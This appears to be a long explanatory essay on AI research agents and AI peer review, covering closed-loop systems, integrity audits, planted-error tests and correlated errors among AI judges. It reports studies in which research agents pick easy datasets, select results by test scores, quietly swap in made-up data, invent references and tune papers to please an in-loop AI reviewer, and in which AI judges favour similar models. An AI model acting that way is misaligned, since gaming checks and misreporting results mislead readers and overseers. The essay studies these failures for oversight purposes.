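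The AI reviewers agreed only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.48 between pairs of reviewers, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They also differed a lot in harshness. GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.3, Claude 3.0 and Gemini 4.2. If Gemini had been the only reviewer, the average submission would have been accepted.

GPT-5's scores differed from the human experts' by 0.9 points on average, Claude's by 1.1 and Gemini's by 2.7. Gemini called one paper groundbreaking and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer thought its experiments looked either unfinished or cherry-picked. These comparisons cover only the 79 papers that the AI reviewers rated favorably. No human expert reviewed the other 174, so nobody knows how many good papers the AI reviewers rejected.

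Bianchi and colleagues concluded that AI reviewers can catch some technical mistakes and could help human reviewers or check papers before submission. They were less positive about the papers, more than half of which had at least one reference that an automated check flagged as possibly invented. Human reviewers found some of the work technically correct but uncreative.

Better papers may also have had more human input. According to the authors' own estimates, AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23% of submissions but only 15% of accepted papers. That 15% is about seven papers, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

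### Beating published methods

ScientistTwo, the Google system that comes close to a closed loop, had a harder task. Nam and colleagues took 107 recent papers from ICLR and two other leading conferences and asked the system to improve on the best human method for each problem. It succeeded on 86. The average gain was 25.2% but the median was 7.7%, so a few very large gains raised the average. Each paper took two to three days and cost about $3,800.

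Even the median gain is impressive, since expert reviewers had recently judged these methods worth publishing. The true gains are probably somewhat smaller, though, because the system tuned its ideas on the same benchmarks used to report its results. Nam and colleagues limit this effect by testing each idea on several datasets. One of the system's methods, for forecasting, also worked on new datasets without retraining, which is better evidence of a real gain.

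The system was also fed its own output. On one problem, splitting text into the units that language models read, it beat the human method by 10.9%, then beat its own first method by 9.6%, and then beat its second by 8.2%. People hope a closed loop will produce successive gains like these, but this is a single example.

Two AI reviewers rated the 86 papers. One of them, ScholarPeer, was already part of the system, which kept revising each draft until ScholarPeer gave it 8 out of 10 or the allowed rounds ran out. It accepted 91.9% of the papers. The other, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, had played no part in the system's development and accepted 72.1%. For 49 of the papers, Nam and colleagues also report how the acceptance rates changed with each round of review and revision:

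| Rounds of revision | Accepted by ScholarPeer | Accepted by the Stanford reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| 1 | 79.6% | 73.5% |
| 2 | 93.9% | 69.4% |

The first round seems to have improved the papers, because a reviewer with no part in the revisions also accepted many more of them. After the second round, only ScholarPeer's approval went up. The drop in the last column is just two papers, but the pattern is what one would expect if the second round mainly fitted the papers to ScholarPeer's preferences. A fully closed loop would not produce the results in the last column, so nobody could make this comparison.

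The two reviewers reached opposite results on whether the AI or the humans did better on the largest group of problems, which came from papers that a conference had singled out as especially good. ScholarPeer accepted 79.7% of these human papers and 93.9% of ScientistTwo's papers on the same problems. The Stanford reviewer accepted 96.9% of the human papers and 69.4% of ScientistTwo's. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that ScientistTwo does not yet match papers of this standard.

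Nine experienced human reviewers also compared 33 of ScientistTwo's papers with accepted papers written by people. They rated the two groups equal overall. ScientistTwo's papers scored higher on the range of their experiments and very slightly lower on the soundness of their methods.

### Who ran the audits

Nam and colleagues also report that ScientistTwo's papers passed an integrity audit. They audited their own system, with a procedure from an earlier Google project that Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, describe. Four people are authors of both papers. The audit consists of four checks:

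- Rerunning the code has to give the score that the paper reports.
- The code must not break the rules of the task, for example by exploiting the way the evaluator calculates the score.
- Every reference has to exist, according to databases of academic papers.
- The method in the paper has to match the method in the code.

Some of the checks rely on AI judgement more than others. Rerunning the code does not rely on it, and looking up references mostly does not. Language models check for rule-breaking and whether the paper matches the code by reading the material several times, and the majority verdict counts.

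All 49 ScientistTwo papers in the published results passed all four checks. Nam and colleagues say on the project's website that every paper goes through the audit. Before the audit, the system runs its own agents to find and repair the same problems. Without that repair, 19 of about 1,800 references were invented, and the written method matched the code in only 38 of the 49 papers. The repair helps readers, but it also means that a clean audit is weaker evidence that a paper is free of mistakes the audit does not look for.

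The same procedure found much worse problems when Meng and colleagues applied it to 75 papers from five systems, including their own. Up to 21% of a system's references were invented, and as few as 42% of its papers had a score that matched on a rerun. Their own system did nearly perfectly, but accurate reporting doesn't guarantee a good paper. When Nam and colleagues gave 21 of that system's papers to the Stanford reviewer, it accepted none.

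An audit would also have missed the mistake in the tomato study, because the reported score and the description of the winning program were both accurate.

### Flaws that do not show in the paper

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested Agent Laboratory and the later version of The AI Scientist for mistakes of this kind. Both systems had to work out the hidden rule that makes some sequences of coloured shapes acceptable. The task was newly invented, so the models could not have seen the answers in training.

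In one experiment, Luo and colleagues had The AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory choose four of 20 datasets on which to test a method. The names were random codes, but each dataset came with its best known score, which was higher for easier datasets. The AI Scientist chose from the easiest group 47% of the time, compared with 18% when it wasn't given the scores. Agent Laboratory had a different problem, taking the first four datasets on the list in 82% of its choices.

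Another experiment tested whether the systems cheated by looking at the test data. Luo and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so that a system could not score much above 80% or 70% without looking. They found no cheating of this kind, but in five of 20 runs, The AI Scientist used only part of the data or made up its own, and in three of those it reported 100% accuracy. Some of the papers didn't mention the change of data.

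The most important experiment tested whether the systems used test scores to choose which results to develop or report. A study is supposed to use its test data only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues took sets of five candidate projects, ranked from best to worst, and swapped the test scores so that the project with the worst training results had the best test score. A system that ignored test scores would have kept choosing as before. The AI Scientist never picked the worst project before the swap, but picked it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the rate rose from 1% to 10%.

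This system has the tomato mistake built into its design. The models that choose among the branches of the tree have access to the test results, so the system can favor lucky results at every step, even without any intent to deceive.

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an AI auditor could find such flaws, some of which they had planted. Half of the projects in their sample were flawed. With only the paper, the auditor was right 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. With the code and the logs of the whole run, it was right 74% of the time, but it still missed about a fifth of the flaws and raised false alarms on 30% of the sound projects. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated paper.

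Their auditor was a small model from early 2025, and newer ones do better on at least some problems. In *DiscoveryAgent*, scientists took true claims from a project, inflated some of them, and asked an AI auditor with full records to find the altered ones. The best auditor scored 0.965 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. This task was easier because an inflated number doesn't match the log. When a method is bad, the log may still match the paper, so the auditor has to recognise the flaw in the method.

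The research agents have improved too, but the problem remains. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) tested seven models in 33 situations designed to encourage bad practice and found an integrity problem in 34% of the results. The models mostly avoided looking at test data, but they did much worse when they should have stopped because evidence was missing. Because these situations were deliberate traps, the rate in ordinary research is probably lower.

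The rate of integrity failures in AI-produced papers may not be very low. For *FARS* (2026), which describes a fully automated research system, reviewers compared the system's papers with the code, logs and raw results. Of their 282 reviews, 44% described at least one integrity failure, although only 17% recorded a formal violation.

A claim can be true even when the records supporting it are missing. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) found that between 42% and 59% of the claims it checked in other systems' papers could not be traced to evidence within a fixed budget. A longer search by a stronger model found support for about two-thirds of these. In a fifth of cases, the claim no longer matched the evidence.

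### How good AI is at execution and design

There is little doubt that AI systems can carry out research when a computer can check the result. In August 2026, an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an AI model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture related to how prime numbers are distributed. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) report in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that the model made every mathematical choice itself and proved a major partial result. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the full hypothesis. A proof checker confirmed every step, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

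Gusev and Bernal Neira of Purdue University also tried less famous problems. They gave groups of ordinary coding agents a topic in optimisation or physical science and told them to make real progress. Within weeks, the agents had produced so many notes, drafts and proofs that the two researchers estimate they would need months to review everything. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they do not claim that everything is correct or new.

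There is good evidence that AI systems can carry out experiments, but only under certain conditions. ScientistTwo's code reproduced every score that Nam and colleagues checked, and it beat most of the human methods. But its problems came with benchmarks that the system could use to check whether an idea was working. In the older systems, code sometimes ran without errors on the wrong data.

Design is harder to judge, and the results are more mixed. ScientistTwo's human reviewers liked its range of experiments and its ablations, but in *FARS* the most common failures were experimental design problems, which appeared in 23% of the reviews. Most of the flaws Luo and colleagues studied are also design flaws, and they are worrying because a well-written paper can hide them.

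The most useful recent test of current models is *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), in which the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. Staff graded the output by hand, and Epoch reports that no model met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher, although the two models are roughly equal on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

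On the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt, and have trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a bad sign for using models to evaluate research by other models. Epoch is only one organisation with its own idea of good work, and the best model averaged a respectable 82%. Still, the gap between the two models shows that we can learn little about open-ended work from a benchmark score.

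### Choosing a question that matters

In most of these tests, a person had already chosen the question. ScientistTwo's 107 problems came from papers that human researchers and reviewers had considered worthwhile. Epoch's staff set its tasks, and mathematicians had considered the Riemann hypothesis important for more than a century. Success on such problems provides very little evidence of whether an agent would have chosen them.

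Results are less impressive when agents choose their own problems. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an agent told to find an open problem in mathematics or a related field and improve on the best known result. In its first run, it picked one that many other agents had been competing on for weeks, and it got the record wrong because it had searched papers but not online leaderboards. An AI audit caught the mistake before the agent could announce a false discovery. The run produced nothing new, but it cost less than $10, so many bad choices are affordable if a reliable check filters them out.

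The astrophysicist Risa Wechsler reviewed papers at Agents4Science that she found technically correct but "neither interesting nor important", according to Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science* (2025). She added that technical skill can hide poor scientific judgement. But another participant, Silvia Terragni, an engineer at the company Upwork, described to ChatGPT the kinds of problem her company deals with and asked for ideas, one of which led to one of the conference's three top papers. Terragni supplied the context and chose among the suggestions, so this is better evidence that AI can generate research ideas than that it can judge them.

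AI may still be able to choose good questions. Few studies have tested this, and the importance of a question may take years to become clear, even to experts. In the meantime, a closed loop has to judge questions some other way. The early version of The AI Scientist had the model rate each of its own ideas from 1 to 10 for how interesting, novel and feasible it was.

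## Can AI reviewers tell sound studies from flawed ones?

Suppose an AI reviewer reads the tomato paper, in which the research agent tried 40 levels of darkening and reported only the one that gave the best result. We can grade this reviewer on whether its verdict matches that of human reviewers, whether readers find its comments useful, or whether it notices the selective reporting.

A reviewer that misses the problem can still agree with human reviewers, who might have passed the paper too. It can also give the author good advice about the figures or earlier work on leaf disease. Only detecting errors bears directly on whether the study is sound.

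Detection is also harder to measure than agreement or usefulness, because somebody has to know what is wrong with a paper before the reviewer reads it. Researchers usually use a *planted-error test*, in which they insert known errors into papers and count how many the reviewer finds. Agreement and usefulness can be measured without knowing the errors in advance, which may be why so much of the evidence is about them.

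### Agreement with human decisions

The AI Scientist reviews its own papers with its Automated Reviewer. To test it, Lu and colleagues gave it papers that people had submitted to ICLR and compared its verdicts with the conference's decisions. One set contained 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, some of which the underlying model may have been trained on. Another set came from 2025, after the model's training data ended.

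Their main measure is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the percentage of accepted papers the reviewer would accept and the percentage of rejected papers it would reject. Tossing a coin or rejecting everything scores about 50%. The Automated Reviewer scored 69% on the older papers and 66% on the newer ones. Lu and colleagues compare these scores with a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, which measured how well human reviewers agreed with each other. The humans also scored 66%.

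But they reached that score in nearly the opposite way:

| | Human reviewers | Automated Reviewer (2025 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers they would also accept | 48% | 83% |
| Rejected papers they would also reject | 83% | 48% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |

The human reviewers rejected many papers that other reviewers had accepted, while the Automated Reviewer would have accepted about half of the papers that the conference rejected. Accepting a bad study is the worse mistake in a closed loop, because the next study builds on it, whereas wrongly rejecting a good one wastes some computing time. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from a different conference and year, and newer models may be less lenient, but "as accurate as human reviewers" is still a poor description of these results.

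Other AI reviewers also agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, a 2026 paper on finance and accounting research, cites two examples. GPT-4's comments overlapped with a human reviewer's about as much as two human reviewers' comments overlapped, and the Stanford Agentic Reviewer's scores agreed with a human's about as well as two humans' scores agreed. Human reviewers often disagree, so this isn't a demanding standard.

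A more basic problem is that human decisions don't measure soundness. Conferences reject sound papers for being dull, and the SCORE project found that journals accept papers that later fail to replicate. If human reviewers tend to overlook some mistake, an AI reviewer that catches it will score lower for disagreeing with them. So a test of agreement can't show that an AI reviewer is better than people.

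The human judgments used to test AI reviewers also increasingly involve AI. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* reports that a detection tool classified about one in five ICLR 2026 reviews as entirely AI-written and found traces of AI in over half. Detectors make mistakes, but if these figures are roughly right, an AI reviewer that matches such a conference's decisions is partly agreeing with other AI.

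Conferences disagree on how much AI to allow in peer review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) surveyed the policies of 26 leading venues for AI and language research. AAAI uses AI reviewing, the computer-vision conference CVPR prohibits it, and the language-technology conference ACL lets reviewers use AI to polish their writing.

### Whether readers find the reviews useful

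King and Worthington's study is the strongest evidence that AI reviews are useful, largely because it compared them with such good human reviews. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on faculty members' papers before journal submission. The study included all 124 eligible papers from 2019 to 2026 and their 134 human reviews. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality.

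Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each paper under two conditions. In one, it had the same guidelines as the human reviewers and no tools. In the other, it had instructions written for an AI and searched the web about 12 times per review.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, judged which review in each pair was better. Judges sometimes favour whichever text they read first, so GPT-5.5 compared each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 picked it both times. GPT-5.5 also compared the reviews on up to seven subjects, such as methods, framing and sources. Three former editors of leading journals judged ten randomly chosen pairs without knowing which reviews were AI-written.

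The AI judge preferred the AI review in every pair, and the editors preferred it in 87% of their judgements, according to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*. The editors' result is more convincing because AI judges may be biased towards AI writing, but it comes from only 30 judgements of the same ten pairs.

For the overall ranking, GPT-5.5 saw the two reviews but not the paper. A judge that hasn't seen the paper can tell which review is more detailed and better argued, but often can't tell whether its criticisms are true. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that King and Worthington later repeated the comparison with the full paper, and the AI review still won at least 132 of the 134 pairs.

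They also checked the claims in each review against the paper. The AI reviews contained incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of human reviews and cited no invented sources. This check comes closest to testing soundness, but it measures whether a reviewer's statements are right, not what the reviewer missed. An AI reviewer of the tomato paper could make only true statements about lighting and leaf shapes and never ask how many settings the agent had tried.

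The study also didn't test whether AI can decide which papers to accept. Under the rapidPeer guidelines, reviewers should give comprehensive suggestions to help the author revise, rather than focus on whether the paper suits a particular journal or meets a specific standard. The papers were faculty drafts, not the work of research agents.

There is less reason than usual to suspect that the researchers wanted this result. King told Times Higher Education that both had expected to find good justification for human reviewing. King also directs the institute that runs rapidPeer, a service that will now have to change what it does.

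Musgrave disputes King and Worthington's interpretation in *The Machine Starts*, calling their paper substantial and interesting but arguing that it overclaims and does not support its headline conclusions. Musgrave also had the paper reviewed by Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model than the study used, and the review supported these criticisms. A second attempt, using King and Worthington's own prompt, produced a generally critical report that recommended major revision. This makes it awkward to cite the paper as a reason to trust AI reviews, although a paper can need major revision and still be right.

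Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts the narrower conclusion that AI reviews can do the job of helping authors improve papers, but holds that deciding what to publish still needs an accountable editor with human reviewers whom the editor trusts. King and Worthington's proposal keeps the editor but makes human reviewers optional. An author would submit the paper with an official AI review and a reply to it, and the editor could then request another AI review or, if necessary, a human one.

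Other comparisons are less one-sided. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at the medical journal *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. They also cite *AI as a peer reviewer*, a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, half of which the journal had accepted. Two editors, who didn't know which reviews were written by AI, rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on five of seven criteria. The AI and the quality of the human reviews varied across these studies, so it isn't very surprising that the results conflict.

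A team at Carnegie Mellon University had expert scientists judge each point in a review separately, without giving the review an overall score. Judged this way, GPT-5.2's reviews matched or beat those of the best human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. This is a strong result, but much less one-sided than winning every paired comparison.

### What AAAI's reviewers and authors noticed

The AAAI-26 pilot used GPT-5 to review all 22,977 papers at a real conference. The model examined each paper's main argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in separate stages. It could search the web for related work and run code to check the mathematics. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. All the reviews were finished in less than a day and cost less than a dollar per paper.

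Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 survey responses, roughly 2,000 on AI reviews and the rest on human reviews. Respondents rated statements about a review from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). AI reviews scored higher than human reviews on six of nine criteria. Their largest advantage was in identifying technical errors, where they averaged 0.67 points more.

The AAAI respondents also thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors than the human ones, by 0.22 points. King and Worthington instead found fewer incorrect claims in the AI reviews. They used a newer model as the reviewer and checked claims against the papers, while the AAAI figure reflects the impressions of readers who knew which reviews were AI-written. Those readers were also self-selected, and authors were more enthusiastic than the people running the review process.

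Among the reviewers and senior committee members who responded, 47% agreed that the AI review had found concerns that a human would have had difficulty catching. But 49% agreed that it had overlooked points that a human would likely have caught, and only 14% disagreed. These answers support using AI reviews in addition to human ones. They are harder to reconcile with replacing human reviewers, unless the points the AI overlooked were minor.

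In the written comments, the most frequent complaint was that the AI reviewer judged novelty, significance and scientific impact poorly. People also complained that it dwelt on minor issues, wrote too much, misread some equations and tables, and lacked a deep understanding of particular fields. A person can ignore a trivial criticism, but a research agent revising its work to satisfy an AI reviewer may run its next experiments to address it.

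Only 14% of the reviewers and committee members said the AI review had changed their view of the paper, so the pilot provides little evidence about what would happen if such reviews decided which papers to accept.

### Finding known errors

Biswas and colleagues also ran a planted-error test. They had a language model edit the source text of 120 papers from the previous year's conference to produce 783 altered papers, each with a single error. The errors included removing an important comparison, misinterpreting the data, breaking an equation, and misrepresenting how the work related to earlier research.

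The AAAI system then reviewed every altered paper, and so did the same model using a single prompt instead of separate stages. Another model judged whether each review identified the specific planted error. People checked 40 of these judgements and unanimously agreed with 39.

| Type of error | Number planted | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main argument | 153 | 35% | 67% |
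| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Experiments and evaluation | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

Detection depends heavily on how the model is used. Reviewing in separate stages raised it from 43% to 64%, though the final review left out some of the errors found along the way. The stage devoted to significance found 53% of the errors of that type, but the final review mentioned only 45%.

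The low figure for significance fits the survey complaints, but flaws in the planted errors partly explain it. Two people inspected a sample of 35 and agreed that 22 were real errors that a reviewer should raise. Both accepted only three of the seven significance errors in the sample, and a sensible reviewer might well have ignored the other four. The result for correctness is easier to interpret because both inspectors considered six of the seven sampled errors valid. The system still missed about a quarter of the correctness errors.

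No human reviewers took the test, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better. It also didn't count false alarms, so a reviewer that objected to every sentence in a paper would score close to 100%.

A medical study from October 2026 compared AI models with human reviewers, and the newest models did far better. Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California and colleagues reused material from a 2008 study in which 607 reviewers read clinical trial reports containing deliberate errors, such as a faulty method of randomly assigning patients to groups. Those reviewers found 27% of the errors. According to Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, the best of 15 AI models, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96%, and the worst found more than half.

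The models might have seen the 2008 material in training, so Rust's team also used 58 trials published in 2026. Detection rates on these trials reached 99%. Gomenyuk (2026) reports in the Russian science magazine N + 1 that two AI models graded the reviews against a fixed answer key, without knowing which model had written each one. Both judges, Fable 5 and Opus 5, come from the company that makes the winning model, but a fixed key leaves less room for favouritism than an open question about quality.

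The gap between AI and people is probably smaller than it looks from these numbers. The 2008 study hadn't asked its reviewers to list every error, so some may have stopped once they found one serious enough to reject the paper. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, called the comparison somewhat unfair because a language model won't stop early. But stopping early can't explain all the errors that people missed. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* describes what seems to be the same experiment and notes that nearly a quarter of the reviewers found at most one of nine significant errors.

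Clinical trials are also a favourable case for AI. The test covered 14 known types of error. The CONSORT guidelines set out what a report of a randomised trial should contain, so a reviewer knows quite precisely what to look for. Most research has no such checklist, and AI may do worse where the reviewer has to work out what could have gone wrong.

### What the detection scores leave out

A reviewer can find more errors by criticising more, but a smaller share of its criticisms then tends to be valid. CMU compared three public AI reviewers on *precision*, which is roughly the share of a reviewer's points that are valid. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer made about 11 points per paper with 60% precision, and OpenAIReview made about 19 with 58%. CMU's own reviewer reached 96% but made fewer than five points per paper. CMU designed both the test and the winning system, so the ranking needs some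 caution.

If four in ten criticisms are wrong or not worth making, someone has to sort them. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) argues that AI reviewers must now determine which criticisms hold up against the evidence, as well as find more weaknesses. Its system uses this check to revise reviews, which made them shorter and better supported without reducing their coverage of important issues. People did the sorting in the AAAI pilot, but a closed loop would have to leave it to another AI.

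AI reviewers can also notice a problem without acting on it. Dishonest authors can fool AI reviewers (Ananya, 2026, *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*). Fabricated papers have won high acceptance rates from AI reviewers, including some that had flagged the problem. A planted-error test would count those reviewers as successful because they noticed it.

Planted errors also differ from many natural ones because they are in the text. If someone changes an equation in a finished paper, it may conflict with the proof or the results, which a careful reader can spot. The tomato paper contains no such conflict, because the 39 other attempts appear only in the agent's logs.

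A 99% detection rate for reported errors is compatible with Luo and colleagues' finding that an AI auditor did no better than chance when it had only the paper, because even a very intelligent reviewer can't count attempts that the paper doesn't mention. A stronger reviewer might, however, know to ask for the logs.

### How many flawed studies get through

Knowing a reviewer's detection rate isn't enough to work out how many of the studies it passes are flawed. We also need to know how many of the studies it receives are flawed and how many sound ones it wrongly rejects.

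Suppose AI reviewers judge 1,000 studies and miss 36% of the flawed ones, the same share of planted errors that the AAAI system missed. Suppose they also wrongly reject 10% of the sound ones, a figure assumed here because the AAAI test did not measure false alarms.

If 30% of 1,000 studies are flawed, the reviewers pass 108 of the 300 flawed studies and 630 of the 700 sound ones. About 15% of the 738 studies that pass are flawed.

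If 700 of 1,000 studies are flawed, the same reviewers pass 252 of the flawed studies and 270 of the 300 sound ones, so about 48% of the studies that pass are flawed. The reviewers are as accurate as before on each kind of study, but their approval is now weaker evidence that a study is sound.

In general, if a fraction *f* of studies are flawed, reviewers miss a fraction *m* of those, and they wrongly reject a fraction *r* of sound studies, then the flawed share of what passes is

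*mf* / (*mf* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *f*)).

The formula makes it easy to try other reviewers:

| Flawed before review | Flawed studies missed | Sound studies rejected | Flawed among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 36% | 10% | 15% |
| 70% | 36% | 10% | 48% |
| 70% | 36% | 50% | 63% |
| 70% | 4% | 10% | 9% |

The third row shows that excessive criticism makes the accepted studies less reliable. If reviewers reject half of the sound studies and still miss 36% of the flawed ones, flawed studies make up a larger share of those accepted. The last row uses a miss rate of 4%, the share of errors that Claude Opus 5.5 missed in the 2008 trial reports. If reviewers did that well on every kind of flaw, most accepted studies could be sound even when most of the studies they review are flawed.

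Nobody has shown that AI reviewers can tell sound studies from flawed ones. Missing an error is also not quite the same as missing a flawed study. The true figure for *m* could be lower than 36%, because a study with several errors gives the reviewer several chances to catch one. It could also be higher, because some flaws don't show in the paper and a reviewer may mention an error without rejecting the study.

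The share of studies that are flawed before review matters just as much. The integrity failures in the *FARS* papers suggest that this share may well be high for research agents, though not every failure invalidates a paper. We therefore can't assume that a reviewer with a good record on human papers will do as well on AI papers, even if it catches the same proportion of errors in both.

The effect is stronger in a loop, because each study builds on earlier ones. Suppose a chain has five accepted studies, a flaw in any one undermines the conclusion, and, for simplicity, flaws are independent. The chance that all five are sound is about 45% if 15% of accepted studies are flawed, and about 4% if 48% are flawed.

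## Do AI reviewers share the authors' mistakes?

A second reviewer is useful only if it can catch what the first one misses. Suppose three AI reviewers read the tomato paper, and each has a 30% chance of missing its flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

Now suppose that half the time the three act as one, perhaps because they all learned statistics from the same textbooks, so they either all catch the flaw or all miss it. The other half of the time they judge independently. The chance that all three miss the flaw is then

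0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3³ ≈ 16%.

Adding reviewers shrinks only the second part of this sum. The first part stays at 15% however many reviewers there are:

| Reviewers | All miss the flaw if independent | All miss it if they act as one half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 16.4% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 15.1% |
| 9 | 0.002% | 15.0% |

These two panels would score the same on a test that grades reviewers one at a time, because each reviewer in both panels misses 30% of flaws. The same arithmetic applies whenever people combine evidence from sources that may fail together, including evidence that an AI system is safe.

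The author may share the reviewers' mistakes too. Suppose the research agent checks its own work before submitting it, and that it and the reviewer each miss 30% of flaws. Suppose also that their results always match on half the flaws and are independent on the rest. Both then miss 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3², or 19.5%, of all flaws. But the reviewer sees only the 30% that the agent missed, so it misses 19.5 out of every 30 flaws it sees, or 65%.

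A reviewer that misses 30% of planted errors could miss 65% of the flaws an AI author leaves in its own papers. Tests with planted errors don't reveal this gap, because testers add the errors after the author has finished checking. If 30% of submitted papers are flawed and the reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones, the higher miss rate raises the flawed share of accepted papers from about 13% to 24%.

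### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

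Some of this agreement may be harmless. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and a mistake in the answer key would make two correct models look wrong in the same way. It is harder to dismiss the finding that models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. The link with accuracy is a problem because people naturally want the most accurate models as reviewers.

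Kim and colleagues also used some models to judge other models' answers. A judge that relies on its own answers will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. As a result, judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. They understated the accuracy of stronger models because they marked correct answers as wrong when their own answers were wrong.

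Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this more directly. They started from a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. The measure counts only the agreement beyond that:

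similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models actually match on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is.

They then had nine models mark 39 models' answers to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

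Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. They say they have shown only a correlation, not that similarity causes the higher marks AI judges give to models like themselves. The study also used exam questions, which are very different from research papers.

### How many opinions a panel contains

More recent studies estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth. If a panel has *n* judges and the average correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the usual formula is

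effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

In the example of three reviewers who act as one half the time, *ρ* is 0.5, so the panel is worth 1.5 independent reviewers.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 models with independent errors. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones.

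When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But on a separate task with fixed right answers, the nine models were still worth only about two independent judges. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people, judging the same kinds of sentences as the models, are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges.

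Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are no more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that correlation, the three models provide as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

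Despite their correlated errors, these judges reached the right majority vote 93% of the time, compared with 60% for a panel of ten judges built from five small open models, whose errors were much less correlated. But the correlation reduces how much extra confidence their agreement should give us.

These tasks have short answers, whereas a long paper gives reviewers more chances to notice different things. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 of them, and all the systems together found 93. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found a similar but smaller gain, from 71.6% for the best model to 83.3% for all models combined.

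This is good evidence that AI reviewers don't all miss the same errors. But pooling is an easier test than voting, because an error counts as found if even one reviewer mentions it. Litvak also did not count false alarms.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. The tomato paper's flaw is also an omission. Reviewers who read the same incomplete paper can miss the same error even if they have nothing else in common.

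### Does AI favour AI?

If AI reviewers share AI authors' habits as well as their mistakes, they might prefer AI-written papers to human-written ones. The results of two large studies seem to conflict on whether they do.

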